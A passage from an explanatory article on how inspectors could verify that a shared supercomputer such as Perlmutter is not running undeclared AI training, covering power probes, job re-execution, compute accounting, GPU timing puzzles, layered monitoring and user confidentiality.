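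The operator also has reason to distrust the probe, because a device attached to a supercomputer could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design. The operator could scan every device, take a random sample apart and limit how much data leaves the building. The verifier could put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and inspect some of the devices at random.

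Ansari argues that equipment doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this standard with nuclear verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Baker and colleagues mention another practice from nuclear arms control that could help here, in which representatives of the inspected country stay with the inspectors throughout a visit.

The volume of data is another difficulty. Probes on all of Perlmutter's GPUs would produce about 47 terabytes a day at 2 bytes per reading, even at 38,000 readings a second, the reduced rate that still worked well for Gargiulo and Kulp. The verifier could process the readings on site or monitor only a sample of nodes. If a hidden job ran on 128 of the 1,792 nodes, a random sample of 50 nodes would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, provided the operator didn't know which nodes were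 in the sample when assigning the job. The verifier would still need a detector that could tell the hidden job from simulation.

### Running a declared job again

A verifier can also ask the operator what each job did and then repeat part of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system for training runs that combines three measures:

1. Firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights from the chip's memory.
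2. The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights.
3. Authorities monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work and the verifier reruns parts of declared jobs on a computer both sides trust.

This could suit simulations, since many already save checkpoints. The center could hand over the program and two successive checkpoints, and the verifier would check whether the program gets from one to the other. If the verifier picks jobs at random, in proportion to their GPU-hours, then

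chance of picking at least one false declaration = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

where v is the share of GPU-hours with false declarations and n is the number of jobs picked. With 5% of GPU-hours falsely declared, 60 checks would include at least one false declaration about 95% of the time.

Simulations can also be difficult to check. A parallel program may add the same numbers in a different order each time it runs, which changes the rounding. In a weather model, these small differences grow, so the verifier could expect a close match only over a short stretch of the simulation. A job that used a thousand nodes may also be too large for the trusted computer.

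### Accounting for the remaining hours

Rerunning declared jobs doesn't reveal undeclared ones. To look for those, the verifier can compare the GPU-hours of all verified jobs with the total the machine could have supplied. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Perlmutter's GPUs can supply about 5.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 95% of them, undeclared work could have used the other 5%, which is equivalent to about 358 GPUs running for all 30 days.

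In practice the remainder may be larger, because supercomputers are rarely full, and ARCHER rarely was either. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the GPUs reported as unused were idle.

Records from someone other than the operator can help a verifier check the operator's telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari tried a small version of this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, comparing the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. At a data center, the verifier could compare the reported power with readings from the electricity company's meter. The operator would need to explain a large gap. But agreement wouldn't prove that the declared jobs had run, since different programs can use the same amount of energy.

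Monfared and colleagues take another approach, designed for cases where neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy. Their method tests how busy a GPU is by giving it extra work:

1. The verifier sends a puzzle that includes fresh random numbers, so the GPU can't have computed the answer in advance.
2. The GPU solves it and returns the answer.
3. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.
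4. After many rounds, the verifier compares the average time with a limit.

A GPU already busy with another job should take longer to solve the puzzles. Some puzzles require many parallel guesses, while others require a long sequence of steps or large matrix products that use the tensor cores. Another test checks whether data are in the GPU's own memory. Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

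The method could help confirm that a supposedly idle GPU is idle, but a delay doesn't show whether the GPU is training a model or running VASP. Puzzles would also disrupt the center's normal work. A ten-second puzzle every ten minutes would take 1.7% of Perlmutter's GPU time, or about 2,900 GPU-hours a day. The loss could be larger, because delaying one GPU in a large simulation can make all the others wait.

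### Combining independent layers

Baker and colleagues propose combining these methods with information from people. Their scheme has six layers: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors for signals such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Together the layers would have to establish four things:

- The operator's declarations are accurate.
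- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known machines do no large undeclared work.
- There are no large hidden machines.

The first item includes checking work declared as non-AI, which would be most of the work on a supercomputer. A violator would look for the easiest of the four to get around, so excellent power sensors at a known center don't help if the same government has another machine elsewhere.

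Several layers of monitoring can detect many more violations than one if they fail independently. Two such layers that each detect 60% of violations would together detect 84%. But NVML, DCGM and LDMS readings don't count as three independent layers when the same operator controls all of them, because one false reading could pass through all three.

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people need the least preparation, although it is unclear how well they would work. They expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people may work better at a shared supercomputer, because hundreds of outside researchers use it. If a secret training run took a quarter of the machine, these researchers would notice longer waits for their own jobs, though they might not know why.

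### Confidential users and closed machine rooms

Researchers aren't the ones being inspected, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements with companies or hospitals. The table shows how each of the main methods would affect researchers and what it would require on a machine such as Perlmutter.

| Method | Works with existing A100s? | Needs access to the machine room? | Risk to users' confidentiality |
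|---|---|---|---|
| Signed GPU counters | No, without added hardware | Probably, to check for tampering | Low if the counters are coarse |
| Verifier's current probes | Untested | Yes | Detailed signals could reveal something about a program |
| Timing puzzles | Probably | Not necessarily | Low |
| Repeating declared jobs | Yes | No, if the center sends the files | High without a trusted computer |
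| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | No | Depends on what people disclose |

Probes are a risk because physical signals can reveal a neural network's structure and weights, as studies cited by Gargiulo and Kulp have shown. Baker and colleagues propose protecting the files needed to repeat a job with a small computer cluster that the verifier supplies and the operator can isolate. The operator would let only a limited result leave the cluster, such as "pass" or "fail". The center might still need its users' permission to hand over their programs and data.

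Some machines will remain closed to foreign inspectors whatever the safeguards, such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart see physical inspection as a substitute for technology that isn't ready, but it is little help when inspectors can't enter the building. Interviews, intelligence and supply-chain records would matter more for these machines.

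Even for a closed machine, a reliable count of its chips limits how much training it could have done. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × time

An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second in dense matrix calculations. Using all its GPUs, Perlmutter would therefore need at least 52 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. At 34% of peak speed, which Heim and colleagues assume in an example, it would take about five months. Without seeing telemetry, a verifier who trusted the chip count could rule out that a 16-bit training run of that size had been completed within any single month. To rule one out over a whole year, the verifier would need to know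 what the machine had been running.
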